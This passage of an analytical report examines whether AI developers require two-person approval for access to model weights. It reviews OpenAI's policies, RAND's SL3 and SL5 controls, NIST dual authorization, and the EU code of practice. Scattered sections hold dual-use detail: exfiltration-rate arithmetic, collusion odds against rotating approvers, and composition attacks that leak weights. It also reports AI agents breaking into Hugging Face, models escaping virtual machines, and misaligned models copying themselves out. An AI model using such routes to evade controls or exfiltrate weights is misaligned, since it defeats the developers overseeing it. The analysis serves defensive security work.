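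Like Anthropic's system, OpenAI's requires a second person's approval, and access expires automatically. OpenAI did not mention a written justification, although a request form would normally ask for one. It also did not specify how many people "multi-party" approval involves. The term may mean the requester and one colleague, or two approvers besides the requester. OpenAI did not give the length of the set period, which could be an hour or three months, or say whether a renewal needs fresh approval. If the holder can renew alone, the approvers have in effect granted standing access.

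How much access one approval grants also matters. OpenAI's approvers grant access to storage accounts, and a single account may hold several models. If a developer kept ten models in one account and approved access for a week, one approval would open ten models for 168 hours, or 1,680 model-hours. That is 420 times as much as the engineer in the earlier example got, which was one model for four hours. OpenAI may well divide its storage more finely, since it says it aims to give people only the permissions they need to do their work.

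To serve that aim, OpenAI connected GPT-4 to the service. When an employee searches for a resource, the model suggests roles (bundles of permissions) that include it. Without this help, people tend to request a broad role they know will work. The model can suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relies on the employee to catch the mistake, and then on the approvers if the role's policy requires several. An approver who sees only a role's name can't easily tell how much access it grants, so adding a second approver may not help in that case.

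OpenAI also requires multi-party approval to merge infrastructure code into the deployment branch, the version its systems run. This would stop an engineer from secretly rewriting the approval service, but only if the service's code and policies pass through that branch. OpenAI did not specify whether they do.

The rule resembles RAND's SL3 rule for sensitive code, except that RAND forbids any means of bypassing the review. OpenAI wrote that research sometimes makes it "vital to allow exceptions", with other controls to compensate. That statement was about its infrastructure in general, so it is unclear whether the exceptions extend to the weights.

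### How firm the 2024 claim is

In the passage on AccessManager, OpenAI wrote that access to weights "requires" approval. Later in the same post, it repeated this almost word for word in a list of protections for weights, but introduced the list with "these measures may include".

A reader who saw only the list could fairly conclude that OpenAI had neither promised nor described anything. In the trade press, however, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI "has implemented" the controls on the list. This is probably right for multi-party approval, because the AccessManager passage supports it without the list's hedged wording. A company writing about its own defences also has some reason to be vague about which are running.

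The claim is limited to the research environment. OpenAI also needs copies of the weights on the machines that answer ChatGPT's users, and the post does not describe who may open those copies. OpenAI also called the post a "current snapshot" and expected its security to change. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still linked to the post in an update on its voluntary commitments, but wrote more generally of "implementing strict access controls" and of tests by insiders and outsiders to protect its training environments and most valuable algorithmic secrets.

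### A limit on destinations instead of speed

OpenAI restricts where outgoing data can go, whereas Anthropic restricts how fast it can leave. OpenAI's research network blocks all traffic to the internet except to addresses on an approved list, which the company keeps short by reaching many services through private links.

A thief on such a network can't send the weights to his own server. But an approved address can receive a complete copy at full speed, so the list alone doesn't slow a theft. The dishonest engineer from the earlier example could still move her two terabytes in four hours if the list included a destination she could use, such as a general storage service where she could open a personal account, as Ding did. Outsiders can't judge how serious this gap is because OpenAI, with good reason, doesn't publish the list.

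A short list of destinations gives the security team fewer places to watch. By 2026, OpenAI also reported some limits on speed for staff who work with a model's parameters through an interface.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties safeguards to what a model can do, as Anthropic's does. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a lower threshold called High and an upper one called Critical.

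OpenAI's security requirement begins at High capability and applies during development as well as after release. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. For a model that is High only in self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists.

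In an appendix, OpenAI lists security practices it "will require" for High models, but some are worded less strictly. Access "must be strictly limited" and protected by strong multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password), but it only "may require additional approvals". Changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review".

OpenAI's rule for the code around the weights is firmer than its rule for the weights themselves, as is also true of RAND's SL3. If an OpenAI employee discovers that one colleague can open a High model's weights alone, there is no breach to report, because the rule for weights says "may". If the employee finds that one person can change critical infrastructure without review, the complaint has a much stronger basis because that rule says "should", although a manager could still defend an exception. OpenAI's appendix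 has no equivalent of RAND's limits on outgoing data.

The word "may" is defensible because the sentence covers "all models", and it would be silly to require several approvals for a small, harmless one. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't use a stronger verb for High models, which it singles out in the same sentence. The appendix's title adds to the uncertainty by calling the contents "illustrative", while the main text requires High models to meet the standard set out there.

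In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, *AI Lab Watch*, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, asks OpenAI to discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic's policy does. The post also suggests that OpenAI plan how to become able to reach SL5 and adopt stronger principles, for instance that even staff should find it really hard to download the weights. The request about attackers is the most useful for judging two-party control, because OpenAI writes that it protects against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a careless contractor to a senior researcher working for a foreign state, and those two call for very different approval systems.

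The 2025 framework had no security standard for Critical models, a gap that became important in August 2026. OpenAI committed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified a standard.

### A framework written for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new framework applies when a model meets the laws' definitions of a covered model, which depend partly on the computing power used in training. A model can therefore fall under it before anyone has found a dangerous ability in it.

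In the security chapter's table of safeguards, OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls ("e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval ...") for unreleased weights. This is OpenAI's most recent public statement linking multi-party approval to weights. It suggests that the company uses such approval for at least some unreleased weights, though not necessarily for every model or every request. Because multi-party approval is only an example, OpenAI could replace it with another control and the statement would still be true.

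The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous, and OpenAI has not defined it in either the 2024 post or the framework. The White House commitments used the same word in 2023. The word could cover all weights that OpenAI has not published for download, including those of the models behind ChatGPT, or only the weights of models that OpenAI has not yet launched. The broader reading makes more sense, because under the narrower one the protection would end at launch, when the weights are worth at least as much to a thief as before.

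OpenAI has separate rules for access to model parameters through an interface. Only authorised staff may have this access, and the company regularly reviews their permissions and limits how fast they can work. It also says that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which does not commit it to keeping a record of who gave access to whom. That record is one of the first things an investigator would want after a theft.

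Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's wording changed from "requires" to "e.g.". The change is only weak evidence that the company dropped the control for some models, because lawyers write documents for regulators with liability in mind and avoid sentences that a single exception would make untrue.

OpenAI promises to record material changes to the framework in a changelog, with reasons, and to publish them within 30 days. It could still change its practice without a changelog entry, because the framework's wording is loose enough to cover both the old practice and the new one.

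### What a cited RAND level would prove

OpenAI does not name a RAND level in the security appendix of its Preparedness Framework or in its Frontier Governance Framework. Both documents cite general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and the Preparedness Framework also cites NIST's SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, the American government's scheme for approving cloud services. None of these determines whether two people must approve access to weights. A company seeking ISO 27001 certification chooses many of its controls after assessing its own risks, and a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company has described. Either process can include or omit two-person approval for access to weights.

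A developer can adopt a RAND level's definition of the attacker without adopting its list of measures, so citing a level can be less informative than it looks, even though RAND wrote its report about weights. The wordings below are invented to show how much depends on whether the developer also adopts the measures.

| A developer's statement | What follows about a second approver |
|---|---|
| "Our security aims to stop the attackers in RAND's SL3." | Nothing. The developer may rely on monitoring, sealed hardware or anything else. |
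| "We have implemented RAND's SL2 benchmark." | Nothing. RAND requires no second approver at SL2. |
| "We have implemented RAND's SL3 benchmark." | Several people approve changes to sensitive code and every full copy of the weights, and security staff review other sensitive actions. |
| "We follow RAND's SL3 benchmark where appropriate." | Nothing, until the developer lists the measures it left out. |
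| "A second employee approves each request to open the weights." | Two-party control over access, whatever the level. |

A developer may have a legitimate reason to adopt only the attacker definition, since it might have found a better way to stop a dishonest employee. But it then claims only a result, so a reader who wants to know whether it uses a particular control has to ask about that control specifically. The last of the five statements in the table cites no level and is the easiest to check.

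### New controls after the Hugging Face attack

During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a different model that was still in development.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was "implementing" stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI did not mention a second approver, and "enhanced" does not indicate what changed. Encryption helps against someone who steals a disk or copies a file without the key, but it does little against an employee who is permitted to use the key, which is the risk a second approver would address.

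One measure comes closer to two-party control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "reduced standing privileges" in the environments where it trains and evaluates its strongest models. People who lose a standing privilege have to request access the next time they need it, presumably through AccessManager or a successor. But OpenAI did not say whether the privileges included access to weights, how many it removed or how many remain. The statement also implies that some people or programs still had standing privileges in research environments two years after OpenAI described a service built around temporary ones. Those privileges may have covered less sensitive systems, for which the policy could always be loose.

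Most of the other new measures monitor or confine AI models, not staff, but they are still relevant because an agent in a research cluster may already be close to the weights. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI monitors its models' use of tools for unauthorised access and data theft, among other things. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

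OpenAI's target needs to be paired with a limit on how much data can leave. At 1.1 gigabits per second, the rate in the earlier example of the dishonest engineer, an agent could copy about 495 gigabytes in that hour, or a quarter of a two-terabyte model. RAND recommends assuming that even a tenth of the weights is useful to a thief. To keep the loss below a tenth, or 200 gigabytes, the developer would have to hold outgoing traffic under about 440 megabits per second, and lower still if the monitor takes time to flag the activity.

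On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber threshold and said stronger safeguards were required. The Preparedness Framework had not defined a security standard for the Critical level, so whether that standard includes approval for access to weights is now a practical question. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. A new version could turn "may require additional approvals" into a rule, which would require little change because OpenAI already does what it described in 2024.

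In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, and the findings included new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that are supposed to keep a program contained). An attacker who escapes a virtual machine on a server that holds weights has a way around two-party control.

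### Staff warnings and an arrest

Employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak internal security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published in November 2026. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

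OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Those controls apply to code, and OpenAI did not say in the reply who can access the weights or who has to approve that access.

Outsiders also gained access to OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared repository, according to the security firm Hacktron AI. It said that in July three of its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Requiring a second approver is partly meant to protect against hijacked employee accounts. The episode is evidence that attackers can take over such accounts at OpenAI, but The Indian Express does not report that the researchers tried to obtain weights, so it is not evidence of what happens when an attacker uses a hijacked account to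 request a model.

Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security flaws. Their account seems to conflict with the 2024 statement that several people approve code before it goes into use. They could both be true if the tools were outside the deployment branch, or if colleagues approved changes after checking only that they worked. OpenAI told reporters that it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly.

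In October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, the case resembles Ding's in that two-party approval for access to weights would not have covered the information he sought.

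### Who has looked from outside

OpenAI described outside security testing in both 2024 and 2026, but neither time did it report whether the testers or auditors examined approval for access to weights, or what they found. In 2024 it wrote that an unnamed leading security consultancy had tried to break into its research environment. In the 2026 framework it cites outside assessments, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants test whether controls worked throughout a period. This looks like progress, since in 2024 the company was still "exploring compliance regimes" for the research environment and thought that protecting weights would need some custom controls.

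In November 2026 OpenAI let four organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The organisations have a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and rules for talking to employees and publishing results. These would be good conditions for inspecting a sample of access requests. "Safeguards" could include such an inspection, but the word more often refers to measures that stop a model from doing harm.

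OpenAI also announced on 2 November that Cathedral, a security start-up, would help test its defences in a coming "security sprint". Days earlier, Cathedral had said that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems. If Cathedral's researchers try to reach the weights with one employee's account, and OpenAI publishes the result, the public will have its first outside evidence about whether OpenAI's approval step prevents such access.

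### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies what developers' policies share, but notes that each reflects a distinct approach to risk. OpenAI's wording therefore doesn't show what these five companies require of themselves.

Their general security controls are also a poor guide to how they control access to weights. Amazon's Nitro system protects customers such as Anthropic, but it does not establish who may access the weights of Amazon's own models, because Amazon decides that itself. A rule that two engineers must approve production code, or that a manager must approve access to customer data, is evidence about weights only if the company states that the rule covers them.

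Nor does the zero that Wang and colleagues gave Meta for weight security show what Meta runs today.

The table leaves the five companies unassessed. This does not mean that they lack the control, or that they have published nothing about it.

| Developer | Document and date | Requirement | Claimed practice | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Post on research infrastructure, June 2024 | None; the post describes practice | Access to research storage with weights "requires multi-party approval" and expires; so does merging code to the deployment branch need such approval | Penetration test by an unnamed firm; no finding on approval reported |
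| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | From the High threshold, access "may require additional approvals"; critical infrastructure changes "should undergo multi-person approval" | None stated for weights | Regular outside audits promised |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | For models that the laws cover, "appropriate" security measures | Access controls on unreleased weights, with multi-party approval as an example | SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification cited; no finding on approval reported |
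| OpenAI | Announcement on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Work on Astra must meet stricter security controls | "Implementing" enhanced weight protections and encryption; no mention of a second approver | None cited for weights |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

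## From benchmarks to testable controls, 2026

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 was a list of advice in ordinary prose, so developers that claimed to follow it could mean different things. On 25 August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* restated the level as a catalogue of 262 proposed controls. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

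The new format matters because NIST's catalogue already has numbered controls that require two people. A developer that cites one of them by number and fills in the blanks NIST leaves in the text makes a claim that someone else can test. But none of NIST's standard baselines include these controls, so the usual certificates do not show whether a company has them.

### The SL3 catalogue

RAND designed the catalogue to counter organised cybercrime and insiders, as it did the 2024 benchmark. The controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, whereas the 2024 report listed 38 across all security levels. RAND expects developers to be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months, which means adding about ten a week over six months or five a week over 12.

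RAND calls the SL3 controls a standardized framework, a firmer term than it used for its 2024 benchmarks. The 2024 report left it unclear whether SL3 required anyone to approve opening the weights. Because the new catalogue is adapted from SP 800-53, readers can ask which dual authorization controls it includes and which actions those controls cover. RAND's summary of the catalogue names no individual controls and does not mention second approvers, automated accounts or AI agents. A developer's statement that it has adopted the catalogue is therefore weak evidence of two-party control unless the developer identifies the relevant control.

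Progress reports are hard to interpret when developers introduce controls gradually. A developer with 261 of the 262 controls in place could truthfully call itself 99.6 per cent finished while one employee could still access the weights alone.

RAND has drawn up a separate list of 19 controls for model weights, none of which requires a second approver. One is to restrict access "using role-based and privilege-based controls". The hypothetical developer whose 200 employees hold standing access would meet this control if each employee had a suitable role. Another is to back up the weights regularly in secure locations, and an approval rule would have to cover those backups too.

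### NIST's dual authorization controls

NIST's main control of this kind is AC-3(2), an enhancement (an addition that makes a basic control stricter) to its control on enforcing access rules. Its single sentence, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft standard for SL5, requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for certain privileged commands or other actions, with a blank for the organisation to list them. NIST explains in a note that two authorised individuals must approve an action before it can go ahead.

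NIST has four further enhancements that apply the same idea to particular actions.

| Control | What needs two people | Use at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Commands and actions the organisation lists | Opening, copying or exporting weights |
| CM-5(4) | Changes to chosen parts of a system | Changing the approval software, the list of approvers or the output limit |
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting chosen audit records | Removing the log of who opened the weights |
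| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying chosen backups | Destroying the last spare copy of a model |
| MP-6(7) | Wiping chosen storage media | Confirming that a retired drive no longer holds weights |

The control on backups stops one person acting alone from destroying a backup, but not from reading it, which is what a thief would do. To prevent that, a developer has to list reading and restoring backups under AC-3(2).

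The control on system changes comes closest to RAND's 2024 rule for sensitive code, and AC-3(2) could cover RAND's rule for full copies. A developer could adopt both controls and still let one person open the weights for an ordinary session, if it left that off its list of actions that need two people's approval.

In its note, NIST also asks organisations to consider the danger of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An AI developer could reasonably require two people to grant access to weights and only one to revoke it. A security officer who sees weights leaving the network should be able to cut the connection without waiting for a colleague's approval.

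NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. If the software picks one of ten approvers at random, a dishonest engineer with one accomplice among them has a one in ten chance of reaching him. But if she can see who received her request, withdraw it and file another, her chance of reaching him at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds 50 per cent by the seventh attempt and 90 per cent by the 22nd. Rotation therefore needs a limit on withdrawn requests, or at least someone who reviews them.

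### What the usual certificates leave out

NIST sorts many of its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets for systems of increasing importance. Other controls belong to no baseline, and an organisation adopts them only if it chooses to or a customer insists. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online version of the catalogue, lists the baselines for each control and shows none for several access controls. All five dual authorization controls belong to no baseline.

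| Scheme | Relation to NIST's catalogue | Dual authorization |
|---|---|---|
| NIST low, moderate and high baselines | Selections from SP 800-53 | Not included |
| FedRAMP High | The high baseline with additions for cloud services | Not included |
| SP 800-171 | Requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information, drawn from the moderate baseline | Not included |
| CMMC Level 3 | SP 800-171 plus 24 requirements from a stricter companion, SP 800-172 | In SP 800-172, but not among the 24 |

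Level 3 is the highest level of CMMC, the US Defense Department's certification scheme for its contractors. SP 800-172 includes a requirement for dual authorization of critical or sensitive operations, but the department did not select it for Level 3.

A developer could therefore satisfy every scheme in the table and still let a single engineer open its weights. It may have added the control voluntarily, but a customer would have to check the developer's security plan for AC-3(2) and the actions listed under it to find out.

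NIST's newer work on AI may not close the gap. In January, NIST (2026) outlined controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, assuming they had already implemented the moderate baseline. It asked for comments on that assumption. Unless the final text adds dual authorization, an organisation could follow both the baseline and the new controls without requiring a second approver.

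NIST also issued a draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the final version may enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Anthropic proposed using government purchasing in this way in 2023. According to Mondaq, the draft shares responsibility among data-centre operators, their tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators. Rules on access to weights need to put at least as much emphasis on the model owner, because its own staff make most of the access requests.

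### Turning AC-3(2) into a pass-or-fail test

As NIST publishes it, AC-3(2) is almost impossible to fail, because the organisation chooses which actions require dual authorization. NIST's guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, therefore has them determine separately whether the organisation has defined those actions and whether it enforces dual authorization for them. A developer could satisfy both by listing only "deleting the company website" and requiring two people for it.

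The hypothetical developer from the earlier examples could fill the blank like this:

> Two authorised people, one of whom may be the requester, must approve each opening, copying or export of the weights of any model on the protected list. Each approval applies to a named model and lasts no longer than four hours.

The second sentence goes beyond NIST's text, which sets no time limit. NIST's note, like RAND's 2024 rule for code, does not specify whether the requester counts as one of the two people. A developer that wants two approvers besides the requester must put that in writing, or an assessor will have no grounds for failing a system that accepts only one.

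With the blank filled, each part of the text predicts what the system will do when someone tries to break the rule.

| Attempt | Result needed to pass | Part of the rule it tests |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks for access and nobody answers | The weights stay closed | Enforcement |
| She approves her own request from a second account | The system refuses | Two people |
| A colleague who is not an authorised approver says yes | The system refuses | Authorised people |
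| She has approval for one model and opens another | The system refuses | A named model |
| She leaves her session running after four hours | The system ends it | The time limit |
| An administrator reads the storage directly, without a request | The storage refuses | Enforcement |
| An AI agent approves through a colleague's open session | The system refuses | People |

The control fails if even one test gives the wrong result, and the developer can't offset that with good monitoring or a strong output limit. The developer may argue, perhaps correctly, that its security is still adequate, but that is a claim about an outcome, like the one in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard.

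The last row depends on the interpretation of NIST's word "individuals". The word ordinarily means people, so a program's approval would not count, however good its judgement. On that reading, if an agent requests the weights on its own behalf, two people must approve, because there is no human requester to count as one of the two.

Automated accounts that load the weights to answer customers need an explicit exemption from the two-party rule. A careful developer would write the exemption as narrowly as the rule, for instance by naming the accounts, the machines they run on and the program they may start. An assessor can then make one more attempt, logging in as a person through an exempt account and trying to read the weights. A developer that leaves the exemption unwritten will probably pass the seven attempts in the table, but these accounts may still be the widest way around its rule.

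### The draft standard for SL5

Work on the highest level took the same route earlier in the year. Version 0.1 of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues dates from March 2026 and comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project of AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, while the draft mentions a technical group of 100. The draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, but note that a listing does not imply endorsement, and their help does not commit either company to the standard.

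The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It has 43 controls, starting with AC-3(2). Nearly all come from SP 800-53, and each has NIST's text followed by guidance for SL5.

The guidance lets organisations decide which operations need two people, but tells them to emphasise those that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. It also requires any dual authorization of an operation on weights to include at least one "custodian", a person cleared to the highest of five personnel levels.

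A trained custodian should be better than an ordinary colleague at spotting a false request. The rule helps less when the requester is a custodian, because she already satisfies it and the second person can be anyone else with authority to approve. NIST's advice on rotation is also less effective when there are few custodians. If a developer has three custodians and one is dishonest, an accomplice outside the group who can withdraw and refile requests has a better than even chance of reaching the dishonest one within two attempts.

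#### Two ways to enforce the rule

The draft accepts either an approval workflow, like the systems Anthropic and OpenAI describe, or split knowledge. With split knowledge, the developer encrypts the weights and divides the key so that no one person can decrypt them.

A well-known way to divide a key uses a straight line. The developer treats the key as a number K, picks a random number a, and gives employee number x the value K + ax. With K = 5 and a = 3, employee 1 gets 8 and employee 2 gets 11. Together they can work out the key, because 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Employee 1 alone knows only that K and a add up to 8, so K could still be any number. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. Any number of employees can hold a share, and any two of them can recover the key, since two points determine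 a line.

Approval workflows and split keys fail in different ways. An administrator who can edit a workflow can switch off its approval step, but cannot obtain a missing key share by changing settings. However, once two people combine their shares, the complete key is in a machine's memory. Anyone who copies it can decrypt the weights alone from then on, because the key, unlike access granted for four hours, does not expire. The obvious remedy is to combine the shares only inside sealed hardware that never releases the complete key, and to route requests through a workflow that records who asked and why.

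#### Two people in the room

All equipment on the SL5 network, including office terminals, must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded area built to American standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping one zone open around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, which requires nine people working 40 hours each, not counting leave.

Only people with custodian clearance may enter without an escort. Everyone else, even staff one level below, needs a custodian beside them the whole time. A researcher without that clearance who works at a terminal all day would therefore need an escort all day, and the draft does not say how many people one escort may watch. A developer will be tempted to give most of its researchers custodian clearance, which would enlarge the group with the most access.

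The draft calls for new background checks on custodians every 13 months, while RAND's 2024 benchmark called for extensive screening every six months at SL3, two levels lower. The draft does add intensive monitoring between checks. It also says that private companies probably cannot vet people well enough for SL5 without government help.

#### Approving code instead of sessions

The weights themselves are kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within the network that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. The draft bans interactive coding there, so the engineer with the garbled answers could not open the weights and examine them for four hours. She would have to write a diagnostic program, get it tested and signed, and wait for its output.

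That moves much of the approval from her session to her code, which a reviewer can read before it runs. But anyone who can sign code alone can run anything beside the weights, so the signing key becomes extremely valuable. A developer that follows the draft should add signing to its AC-3(2) list, though the guidance does not mention signing.

The draft warns that weights can leak even if reviewers approve every program, because an attacker can combine several permitted operations to carry data out. In such a composition attack, one program might return a harmless-looking average of some weights and another the same average with one weight left out. Comparing the two results reveals that weight. The draft suggests having the hardware accept operations only in an approved order, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked for leaks in combination.

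As a last barrier, hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, even if nobody notices a theft. In 2024, RAND suggested a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, but the draft gives no figure and lists the threshold among its open questions. NIST's control on preventing data theft also requires regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out, although the draft leaves their frequency blank. AC-3(2) does not itself require testing.

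The draft treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions. It does place the experiments a model writes and runs in confined, low-privilege environments outside the enclaves. The model's weights must be inside an enclave whenever it runs, so this arrangement separates the weights from the code the model produces.

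#### Who declares the standard met

The developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager decides whether a facility meets the physical requirements, while a government official decides for government facilities of this type. The draft lists as an open question whether private self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. Future versions are to map SL5 to existing frameworks, including FedRAMP High. Because FedRAMP High lacks NIST's controls on system changes and audit records, the task force would have to add them separately, as it did with AC-3(2).

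RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. The new design achieves it by giving up flexibility. The software is fixed, connections are limited and some are physically one-way, and few people can enter. These restrictions leave less for a second person to approve, but they do not suit a laboratory that changes its models every week. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

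### Why know-how needs a different control

RAND's report on algorithmic insights, published on 20 July 2026, applies the same five-level approach to the techniques behind the models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal this knowledge. The people they consulted rated recruitment, manipulation and other human methods as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

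The central measure is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know a whole technique. In their summary, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not mention multi-party approval at any of the five levels. At the third, which introduces protection against insiders, they list formal data classification, insider-threat programmes, divided networks and supplier checks.

An approval step requires a point at which a system can refuse access. Opening a file of weights provides one, but a researcher who already understands a training method can describe it to a friend without requesting access to anything. Approval could still help control entry to a compartment, for instance when someone asks to join a project or read its code. That would address the complaint from OpenAI's staff about the company's shared code repository. It would limit what each person learns, but would not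 control how they use that knowledge afterwards.

The levels for know-how also assume that a developer protects its weights to an appropriate level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. RAND's approval rules for code and copies therefore apply to a developer that picks SL3 or higher for its weights. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. One careless conversation might reveal how such a company trained its model, even though a thief might need several approvals and two years to extract the useful part of the model itself.

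## What laws and public agreements demand, 2025 to 2026

The European Union's code of practice for AI models and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all deal with the security of model weights, but none requires a second person to approve access. The European code lists security measures that a company must take or replace with equivalents, while the state laws require a company to publish its own safety framework and comply with it. Two-party control can therefore become a legal duty in those states only if a company promises it in its framework.

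### The European code's list of measures

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool. Following it is not conclusive proof that a company has met the Act's requirements.

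A company that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is almost exactly RAND's description of the criminals at SL3. They must also include insiders, which the code defines to include senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that copy themselves out. Anthropic's footnote of May 2025 excluded everyone who could request access to the weights, an exclusion that a signatory could hardly write into its Security Goal.

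An appendix lists the measures. The company keeps a register of every device that stores weights, encrypts the weights and sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It explicitly authorises the people and software that need access, requires them to use multi-factor authentication, and checks the list at least every six months. It limits how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. The code's additional measures against insiders are background checks, training, sandboxes around models and checks for tampering with training data.

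A manager could satisfy the authorisation rule by signing a list in January and July. Everyone on the list would have standing access for six months at a time, compared with four hours for the engineer in the earlier example.

The glossary gives some support for a stricter reading. Signatories must take appropriate measures to meet their goal, "including" those in the appendix, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. If the goal covers a senior researcher who can open the weights directly, background checks and training may not be enough to meet it. The Commission's AI Office could then ask what stops that researcher from taking the weights without anyone else's help. A signatory could answer with either a second approver or an interface that cannot release the weights.

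Two-party control might also help a company that can't adopt a listed measure, because a signatory may substitute another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer whose work requires 200 people to have direct access could use short, approved sessions instead of limiting access to a few people. It would have to justify the substitution to the AI Office.

The code clears up one ambiguity in OpenAI's framework and the state laws, which refer to "unreleased" weights without defining the word. Signatories must maintain their security measures until anyone can download the weights or the company has securely deleted them, so the weights behind a commercial chatbot must stay protected after launch. Models less capable than one whose weights are already public are exempt. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but a company's security commitment for a model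 could end on the day a rival publishes the weights of a more capable one.

### What the Commission sees, and what it can do

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory gives the AI Office a report describing its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. The report also covers how far the measures align with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The signatory may redact its own report only where national security law requires, and generally must update it every six months for its most capable models.

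The AI Office should therefore learn whether a signatory uses a second approver, but the public may not, because the signatory publishes only a summary, and only as far as managing the risks requires. The code also does not guarantee an outside check. It calls for independent security reviews if the signatory's own expertise is inadequate, and the signatory decides whether it is.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself.

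### Three state laws and one clause on weights

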